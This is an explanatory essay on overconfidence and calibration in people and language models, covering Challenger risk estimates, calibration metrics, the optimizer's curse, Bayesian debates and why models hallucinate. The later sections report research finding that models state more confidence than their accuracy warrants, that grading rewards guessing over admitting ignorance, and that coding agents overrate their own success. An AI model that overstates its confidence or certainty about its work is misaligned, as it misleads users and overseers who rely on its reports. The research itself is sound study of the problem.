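# Overconfidence in prediction, and whether an AI that knows its limits would make fewer mistakes

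## Confidence, calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

Overconfidence in prediction means being surer of a forecast, or of an answer, than one's record of being right can justify. Psychologists have measured it in people since at least the 1970s. Many of their tools come from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 a way to score forecasts that take the form of probabilities, and computer scientists now apply the same tools to AI systems. The subject matters because people and machines act on what they predict, and someone who is too sure goes ahead where a more doubtful person would have waited, checked or asked. (Choices also go wrong because the chooser wants the wrong things, however good the forecast, but that is a separate fault.)

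In January 1986, after 24 successful shuttle flights, NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on the 25th. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, reports that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

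A better estimate was available from past flights. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the day. There had also been warnings on earlier shuttle flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion, yet on one flight it reached a third of a ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials cited a safety factor of three when they cleared Challenger for its last flight.

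Later work suggests that even the engineers were too sure. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the early risk with the knowledge from 30 years of flights and found that it had barely improved over the first 25. A news report reposted on collectSPACE, a website for space enthusiasts, gives the resulting figures: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. By that reckoning the engineers were out by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of ten thousand. (A NASA official later gave the agency's old estimate as 1 in 10,000, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, which narrows the gap without closing it.)

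A forecaster's *credence* in a claim is the probability they give to it. The probability someone states can differ from their credence, and Feynman left open for whose benefit the managers quoted their number. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80% are true. *Discrimination* is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. *Overconfidence* is a failure of calibration in which the stated probabilities of being right or succeeding exceed the actual rate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compute it as average confidence minus accuracy. They tested 11 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the questions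 right, so their overconfidence was nine percentage points.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists had long called "overconfidence". Overestimation is overrating one's own performance or chances, as when a student believes she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs or estimates are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

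People can make one of these errors without making the others. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. Moore and Healy found that changing how researchers ask the question can reduce it but does not reverse it. Calling someone "overconfident" is therefore incomplete without saying which error they make. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) measured all three errors in the same people, who were judging whether videos were AI-generated. Their average estimate of their own score was within a percentage point of their actual average, and their certainty about individual videos was also about right. But they placed themselves almost 13 percentile points too high among the other participants.

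Overprecision can ruin a business even when its forecasts are not biased toward optimism. In November 2021 Zillow Group (2021), an American property company, announced that it would close its business of buying and reselling homes. Between July and September it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by about $304 million. On the earnings call, Zillow Group told investors that its price forecasts had missed in both directions, by much more than it had modeled as possible. Lowering the forecasts would not have fixed this, because the company needed wider ranges and a business that could survive prices anywhere within them.

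Language models also often draw their ranges too narrowly. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news. The best model's ranges contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and coverage dropped for very large quantities. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested some older and smaller models, whose 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Recent models did better in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which had them predict the results of economic experiments that first became public after the models' training data ended. Their 80% ranges contained the true result about 80% of the time.

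Many studies of AI, like many studies of people, measure confidence as the probability that a given answer is right, rather than using ranges. Moore and Healy point out that this mixes two kinds of overconfidence. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone overrates both her performance on that question and the precision of her knowledge, and researchers can't separate the two errors using that one probability.

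### How to measure calibration

The basic tool for checking calibration is the reliability diagram. An analyst sorts a forecaster's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and calculates the share of answers in each bin that were right. The analyst then plots that share against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

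Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, where each bin counts in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure in the literature on AI calibration, but it has defects. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the result shifts with the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. ECE also ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately. The worst defect is that a forecaster can push ECE toward zero by giving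 its overall success rate as its confidence every time.

The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. Suppose a claim has a 0.6 chance of being true and the forecaster states a probability q. The expected score is 0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q², which simplifies to 0.24 + (q − 0.6)². The forecaster can't change the 0.24, and the second term is zero only when q = 0.6. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

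In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty. It is the squared gap between each probability the forecaster uses and how often the claims given that probability came true, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution is a credit. It is the average squared gap between how often the claims given each probability came true and how often claims came true overall, so it grows as the forecaster separates likely claims from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and equals b × (1 − b) if a share b of all the claims is true.

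AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a forecaster who adds ten points to every confidence keeps the same AUROC.

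For ranges, the equivalent of calibration is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the truth. A forecaster can get full coverage by giving extremely wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also use an interval score. It penalizes wider ranges and adds a penalty for each miss, which for 90% ranges is 20 times the distance between the range and the truth.

These measurements require only a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and most AI benchmarks could supply both. Developers still seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

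### Three forecasters and the same hundred claims

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each assess the same 100 claims of the form "this answer is correct", and 60 of the claims are true.

Ann gives every claim a probability of 0.6. She misses by 0.4 on the true claims and by 0.6 on the false ones, so her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

Ben divides the claims into two piles of 50. He gives each claim in the first pile a probability of 0.9, and 45 of them are true. He gives each claim in the second a probability of 0.3, and 15 are true, so he is calibrated on both piles. His scores on them are 0.09 and 0.21, which average to 0.15.

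Carol says 0.9 every time. Her score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

| | ECE | AUROC | Reliability (penalty) | Resolution (credit) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: always 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben: 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Carol: always 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which 40 claims are false, so her forecasts wouldn't help someone decide which claims to check before acting. With Ben's forecasts, the same person could check only the 50 claims he rated 0.3 and find 35 of the 40 false ones. Carol's forecasts are the dangerous ones, because anyone who believed them would expect ten false claims when there are 40.

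Carol's score is also easier to improve than Ann's. Anyone who has seen her track record can replace each 0.9 with 0.6, which lowers her score from 0.33 to 0.24. Her forecasts are then the same as Ann's, and this kind of correction can't improve them further. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair reliability after the fact but cannot improve resolution. To match Ben's score, Ann and Carol would have to know more about the individual claims.

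Real systems do end up in Ann's position. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared ways of measuring confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models. One was to ask the model how sure it was, and another was to draw ten answers to the same question and see how far they agreed. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence (after statistical correction) had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. But agreement among the samples had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall success rate, so a researcher who looked only at ECE would have picked the wrong signal.

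Specialists disagree about whether calibration or the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because a user who reads "90% sure" needs such answers to be right about 90% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because raw confidence numbers are often on the wrong scale but can still be informative. The second position seems stronger where somebody keeps records and can use them to correct the scale. A person talking to a chatbot usually cannot do this, so a badly scaled number misleads them.

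### Single outcomes and sets of cases

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. If a forecaster gives a claim 90% and it turns out false, the forecaster hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since one in ten such claims should be false. A good outcome doesn't show that a forecast was right, either. If the risk to each shuttle flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 79%. NASA's clean record was therefore almost useless for deciding whether the engineers or the managers were right. Feynman compared relying on such a record to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

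Extreme forecasts are a partial exception. If the managers' forecast of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. On the engineers' figure it was 22%, nearly 900 times higher. One accident cannot strictly refute the managers' forecast, but it is strong evidence against it, and the record of 2,900 earlier rockets was already evidence against it.

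Calibration has to be measured over many cases, and the result can depend on which cases the tester chooses. Ann is calibrated over all 100 claims, but her 0.6 is 30 points too high for the claims Ben rated 0.3 and 30 points too low for the rest. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested show a similar pattern, with overconfidence on hard logic questions and underconfidence on easier science questions. A test made up mostly of easy questions would have given a very different result.

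Calibration can fail in the cases that matter most. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) reports 90% ranges for wind speed that contained the true value 91.7% of the time across all storms. For rapidly intensifying storms, the ranges from every method in the study contained it less than 90% of the time, and for Hurricane Otis they missed the largest changes.

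Prediction ranges that are well calibrated one year can also be poorly calibrated the next. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) fitted 90% ranges for university intake to data from 2024, when they contained the true figure 89.3% of the time. In 2025 a reform changed the admission rules, and coverage fell to 74.6%. The average width of the ranges had also fallen that year, from about 66 to about 51, because the method based them on 2024, a stable year.

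## Why people and careful statistical reasoners end up too sure

A forecaster with no wish to look good can still end up too sure, and so can one who follows the laws of probability exactly. People often blame overconfidence on vanity, which may explain some of it.

### Guessing one's own score

Moore and Healy modeled what a student should conclude after finishing a quiz but before learning her score. Before the quiz, she expects a score of m. Her actual score X is the sum of S, the average score on this quiz, and L, her own luck or skill relative to other people. Afterwards, she has a gut feeling Y about her score, which equals X plus a random error E. The model assumes that gut feelings are right on average and that she knows how noisy hers is.

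Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives her best estimate. Write v_S, v_L and v_E for the variances of S, L and E, which measure how widely she expects each to vary:

estimate of own score = m + w × (Y − m), where w = (v_S + v_L) / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

The noisier her gut feeling, the smaller w is and the closer she stays to what she expected beforehand. (The article prints a different weight, which contradicts its statement that a student with an error-free signal would believe it completely.) Her gut feeling is a weaker guide to other people's scores, because part of it reflects her own luck or skill, so for their scores the weight is only v_S / (v_S + v_L + v_E).

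Suppose she expects 5 out of 10, v_S equals v_L, and v_E equals the two combined. She then puts a weight of one half on her gut feeling when she estimates her own score, and one quarter when she estimates other people's. Her beliefs, on average, are these:

| | Hard quiz: everyone scores 2 | Easy quiz: everyone scores 8 |
|---|---|---|
| What she thinks she scored | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| What she thinks others scored | 4.25 | 5.75 |

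On the hard quiz she overestimates herself by 1.5 points and still thinks other people beat her. On the easy quiz she underestimates herself and thinks she beat them. Psychologists call people's tendency to overestimate their own performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones the *hard–easy effect*.

Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. On the hard quizzes the students averaged 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones they averaged 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. Compared with another participant, they placed themselves 1.36 points too low on hard quizzes and 0.48 too high on easy ones. Their estimates of their own scores did not get steadily more accurate over the 18 rounds, although they saw the correct scores after each round.

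The same reasoning may explain some odd findings outside the laboratory. Beginning drivers think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better. Smokers overestimate their chance of lung cancer, yet believe they are at less risk than other smokers.

In the model, the student looks overconfident on the hard quiz even though nobody reasons badly, because the researcher knows that the quiz was hard and she can only partly tell. The real students' expectations were also sensible. They predicted an average score of 5.36 beforehand, and the actual average across the three levels of difficulty was about 5.2.

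### The optimizer's curse

The student in the model discounts a surprisingly good signal because some of it is probably luck. People who compare several options and take the best-looking one often skip that step. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the resulting disappointment the "optimizer's curse". Ben-Haim (2019) works through their examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth exactly 0, using unbiased estimates with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if the company picks that project, it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten projects, the disappointment averages 1.54.

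A short proof shows that the curse is general. The company chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. So the estimate minus the true value is at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. For the best option, this difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the expected disappointment is zero or more.

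The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, since the company then picks the best one more often. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, it picks the best one 73% of the time, and the disappointment averages 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The pair, who named the curse, had first reported 0.22 because of an error in their simulation. The curse also weakens when all the options share an error. If a company compares several ways of developing one oil field and has overestimated how much oil there is, every plan looks too good, but the mistake doesn't affect which plan it picks.

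Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse", because the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to treat each estimate as a noisy signal and combine it with what one knew beforehand. When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the correction is:

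corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

Here V is the raw estimate, σ² is the variance of its error, and m and τ² are the mean and variance of the true values of options of this kind. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage* because it pulls estimates toward m. It is the same calculation as the student's. If all such projects are worth the same, τ² is 0, every corrected estimate equals m, and the disappointment disappears. If true values vary as much as the errors do and m is 0, a project that looks worth 1.54 has a corrected estimate of 0.77.

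The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that someone who chooses by corrected estimates has an average disappointment of zero and, on average, chooses at least as well as before. If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers the winner's expected value without changing the ranking, but if some are noisier than others, the ranking can change. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the problem, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50.

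The correction depends on the chooser knowing how noisy the estimates are and how much the true values of such options vary, and Ben-Haim questions where anyone would get those distributions. People who know little tend to assume that true values vary more than they do, so they shrink their estimates too little and some of the disappointment remains. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) aims to reduce this problem in series of experiments by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

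Another solution needs no such assumptions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* recommends making two independent estimates of every option, using one set to choose and the other to predict the winner's value. The luck that helped an option win doesn't carry over to the second estimate, but the choice uses only half of the information. A similar problem occurs in Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error. Q-learning repeatedly takes the highest of its noisy estimates of what each action is worth, so the estimates drift upward. Double Q-learning applies the same solution, picking the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another.

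### Ranges that are too narrow

Shrinkage moves a person's best guess, but people can also be too sure of a guess that is right on average. Moore and Healy admit that their model does little to predict when this error, called overprecision, should occur.

In the classic studies that Moore and Healy review, the ranges people were 90% sure of contained the truth 30% to 50% of the time. If people's errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the truth half the time would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Ranges that contain it 30% of the time would have to be more than four times as wide.

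One explanation for overconfidence is that people can hold only a few examples in mind, and these seldom cover the full range of possibilities. Moore and Healy designed their experiment to avoid this. They asked each student to give a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, and paid them under a rule that made honest probabilities earn the most on average. For each student, they worked out the range of scores whose total probability came closest to 90%. On average, students gave these ranges a 90.5% probability, but the ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

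The error was smaller when the students knew more. Their ranges contained the true score only 55.1% of the time before they saw a quiz, and 85.6% of the time after they had taken it. The early studies mostly asked about things that people knew little about, which probably helps explain their very low hit rates. The students had some sense of where they were unsure, since those whose estimates were furthest off also gave the widest ranges.

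In *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a later book by Moore, Krueger and Heck suggest that people give narrow ranges partly because they dislike uncertainty and feel that others expect precise answers. They also think overprecision is partly a statistical effect, because a 90% range can easily be too narrow but has little room to be too wide. By their reasoning, 50% ranges should tend to be too wide, but Moore and Healy had already found overprecision in ranges from 50% to 80%.

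### Forecasters who cannot doubt their own model

A forecaster can also get too narrow a range by calculating correctly from a wrong model. Suppose she assumes that every day has the same chance of rain, whatever the weather was the day before. In her town it rains on half of all days, but the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. After a few years of records, she forecasts close to 50% every day. It rains on about half of those days, so she looks calibrated, but her forecasts for days after rain are 30 points too low. Her 90% range for the number of wet days in the next 1,000 days is 474 to 526. It would contain the true number only about 60% of the time, because wet and dry days come in streaks, which doubles the spread of possible totals.

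The example adapts one from Dawid (1982). *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proves a theorem about forecasters whose probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and who learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast. The theorem applies to any endless series of selected days, as long as the decision to include a day comes before its outcome. If p is the share of the selected days so far on which it rained, and π is the average forecast for those days, then the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that the gap between p and π shrinks to zero as the days go on.

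The reason is that each forecast, judged by the forecaster's own probabilities, is right on average given everything she knew at the time, so she expects her overestimates and underestimates to cancel out. The forecaster in the example will fail the check on days after rain, but she is certain that she will pass it and every other such check.

Dawid saw that this leaves a coherent forecaster unable to learn from a bad record. Suppose that each day she names a temperature and gives the day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it, but the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. By her own probabilities, each day was an independent coin flip, so she has to treat the record as a very unlikely coincidence. If she corrected her next forecast because of it, she would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information.

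He found this hard to accept because it breaks what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give zero probability to something that might happen. He argued that people should be as ready to modify or discard their own probabilities when predictions fail as they would be with a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. He granted that this is incoherent and might not improve forecasts. He also wondered whether a coherent set of beliefs could include its own corrections, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can.

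The statistician Joseph Kadane was less troubled. In a comment published with Dawid's article, he pointed out that coherence is a very mild requirement, since even someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no others is coherent. The theorem also concerns an infinite future, so no finite record can contradict it. That is true but doesn't help much in practice, because the forecaster who ignores runs of weather would also give a tiny probability to the failures she will see in her first thousand days.

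The philosopher Gordon Belot turned the problem into an objection to Bayesianism, the view that rational people hold coherent probabilities and revise them by Bayes's rule. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), he imagines a Bayesian who sees an endless string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time. She has to judge whether the whole string is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. Any finite beginning fits both answers. Suppose she is open-minded, so that whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would make her at least 50% confident that the string is periodic and others would make her less confident than that. An opponent who chooses the digits can then move her back and forth between the two forever, so that she never settles on an answer.

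Belot proved that strings of this kind are "typical" in a topological sense, which means roughly that the exceptions are sparse among all possible strings. Yet the Bayesian must be certain beforehand that she will not encounter a string of this typical kind. He concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), also by Belot, extends the argument to calibration. There an opponent can use an even simpler method, making it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

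However, "typical" in this sense does not mean likely. Belot notes that every probability distribution gives zero probability to some set of strings that is topologically typical. The weather does not respond to forecasts, so a weather forecaster has little reason to fear Belot's worst cases, though someone facing an intelligent opponent might have good reason to.

Other philosophers have tried to defend Bayesian modesty. Elga (2015) argues in *Bayesian humility* that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the argument against people who give every claim one exact probability, but argues that it does not extend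 neatly to people whose probabilities are imprecise. Both replies give up part of the standard theory to make room for modesty. Neither helps the rain forecaster find her mistake, because for that she has to check her record and be willing to change her model.

### Whether miscalibrated people are irrational

Psychologists have usually attributed miscalibration to flawed reasoning, but critics argue that some of it comes from how researchers choose questions. People judge unfamiliar matters by clues that usually work. For example, someone who assumes that the colder of two cities is farther north will be right about most pairs, and can sensibly be 80% sure. But a quiz writer who wants an interesting question picks Rome and New York, where the clue fails because Rome is both warmer and farther north.

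Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues argued in 1991 that researchers should draw questions at random from a subject people know. Overconfidence falls when researchers do this. Moore and Healy think this is partly because random draws include more easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate themselves.

Regression to the mean is another complication. When two measures are only loosely related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Krueger and Heck simulated 5,000 people whose estimates of their own scores were loosely related to their true scores, and whose estimates of other people's scores were even more loosely related. All three quantities had the same average, 50, so the simulated people had no general tendency to flatter themselves. The simulation still reproduced the hard–easy effect. With the settings Krueger and Heck used, people who scored 20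 estimated on average that they had scored 33.5 and that others had scored 44.

The simulated people still made errors, though. When they are grouped by expected score instead of actual score, those who expected 80 scored only 66.5 on average. A good Bayesian would have known how noisy her sense of her own score was and given a lower estimate. The hard–easy effect can therefore appear whether or not people shrink their estimates correctly, so researchers can't use it alone to determine which kind of people they have tested.

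The philosopher Kevin Dorst takes the criticism further in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023). He argues that being rational is less closely tied to being right than calibration research assumes, and that rational people can often expect to be miscalibrated on a particular set of questions. Suppose someone is 70% sure of every answer on two tests. She gets 90% right on one and 50% on the other, and could not have known beforehand which was harder. Over both tests she is perfectly calibrated, but a researcher who gave her only the hard test would find her 20 points overconfident. Dorst concludes that researchers should work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on their questions, and compare real people with that figure instead of with perfect calibration.

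An older result supports him. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) found that coherent people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Questions on one test are often not independent, because a person who has misunderstood the subject will get many of them wrong. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

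These objections greatly weaken the case that the hard–easy effect shows irrationality, but they do less to explain overprecision. If the students' ranges were too narrow only because they didn't know which quizzes were hard, their ranges should have been too wide on the easy ones. Moore and Healy found that confidence exceeded accuracy on easy, medium and hard quizzes, in every round, and for other people's scores as well as the students' own. The students also learned the true scores after each round, and Kadane and Lichtenstein showed that coherent people who learn all the earlier outcomes should always expect to be calibrated. A student who had allowed that her gut feelings might be noisier than they seemed would have started to give wider ranges.

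Some overestimation is also hard to excuse. Collins reports in *Overconfident about overconfidence* that professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of their six-foot putts, when the average is closer to 55%. The putts weren't chosen to be unusually tricky, and the golfers see the result of every one.

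## Why AI models are overconfident, and by how much

Language models can become overconfident because of how developers train them. Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, and the result is called a base model. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces a model that is bound to get some facts wrong, and that post-training then rewards it for guessing when it should admit that it doesn't know.

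### Facts with no pattern

*Hallucinations* are plausible falsehoods that a language model presents as true. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur across millions of sentences. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can only guess a birthday that wasn't in its training data.

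A base model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly. A base model gives a probability to every possible piece of text, and pretraining penalizes it for giving low probabilities to what people wrote. The same penalty tends to make base models calibrated. Suppose a model produces a large group of sentences more often than they occur in real text. Scaling down the probabilities of the whole group would reduce the penalty, so further training will usually remove the excess.

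Calibration in this sense concerns the probabilities inside the model, not the confidence it expresses in words. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would assign each date a probability of about 1/365. But its answer would give only one date, without showing the user that the other 364 were about as likely.

Kalai and colleagues prove that calibrated models must make such errors by comparing writing with an easier job, sorting true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the text the model learned from, and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. Write E for the number of possible false statements and V for the number of valid ones. An examiner counts the model as answering "true" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/E. Then:

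model's error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in real text.

On the test, the model can accept a false statement or reject a true one. It accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, so the share of false statements it accepts can't exceed its probability of writing one of them. It rejects a true statement only if the statement's probability is below that cutoff. A calibrated model writes statements below the cutoff as often as they occur in real text, but the true ones can make up at most V/E of its output, so any others it writes must be false. Adding the two cases gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because true and false statements each make up half the test.

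For birthdays, V/E is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the model has no information about a set of birthdays, it gets about half of the test wrong, and the bound implies that nearly every date it gives for them is false.

To estimate how common such facts are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, roughly 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower by δ plus other corrections, which total about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and about one point with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the bound, so the bound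 can't be raised much.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and base models can repeat them, so actual error rates may be higher. Models also make mistakes when they handle an existing pattern badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

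A finished product doesn't have to hallucinate. A program that looked up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would not be calibrated in the sense above, because it would not write the way people do. Developers therefore have to teach models after pretraining to say "I don't know" when they are unsure, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

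### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Students face the same incentive in exams that don't penalize wrong answers, and many bluff. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer that contains made-up details.

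OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper, shows how this kind of scoring can mislead. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. (Some newer benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers, which reduces the incentive to guess.)

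Post-training can also worsen the calibration that pretraining produced. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning.

Training that rewards only right answers may be one reason AI models are overconfident. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while a model that always picks A will be right 60% of the time. The training therefore pushes the model's probability of writing A toward 100%, so that probability no longer shows how likely A is to be right.

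The argument about grading explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains less well why they claim to be sure. On a right-or-wrong test, "Probably September 30, but I'm guessing" earns the same point as "September 30" if the date is right, so the test neither rewards nor penalizes a model for saying it is 90% sure. The proof also doesn't show how much of the hallucination in any particular product comes from grading.

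### Agents that misjudge their own work

The gap between confidence and success can be very large when models work as *agents*, which carry out tasks in many steps by running programs and using other tools. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models on 100 coding tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. These tasks are substantial, changing 107 lines of code on average.

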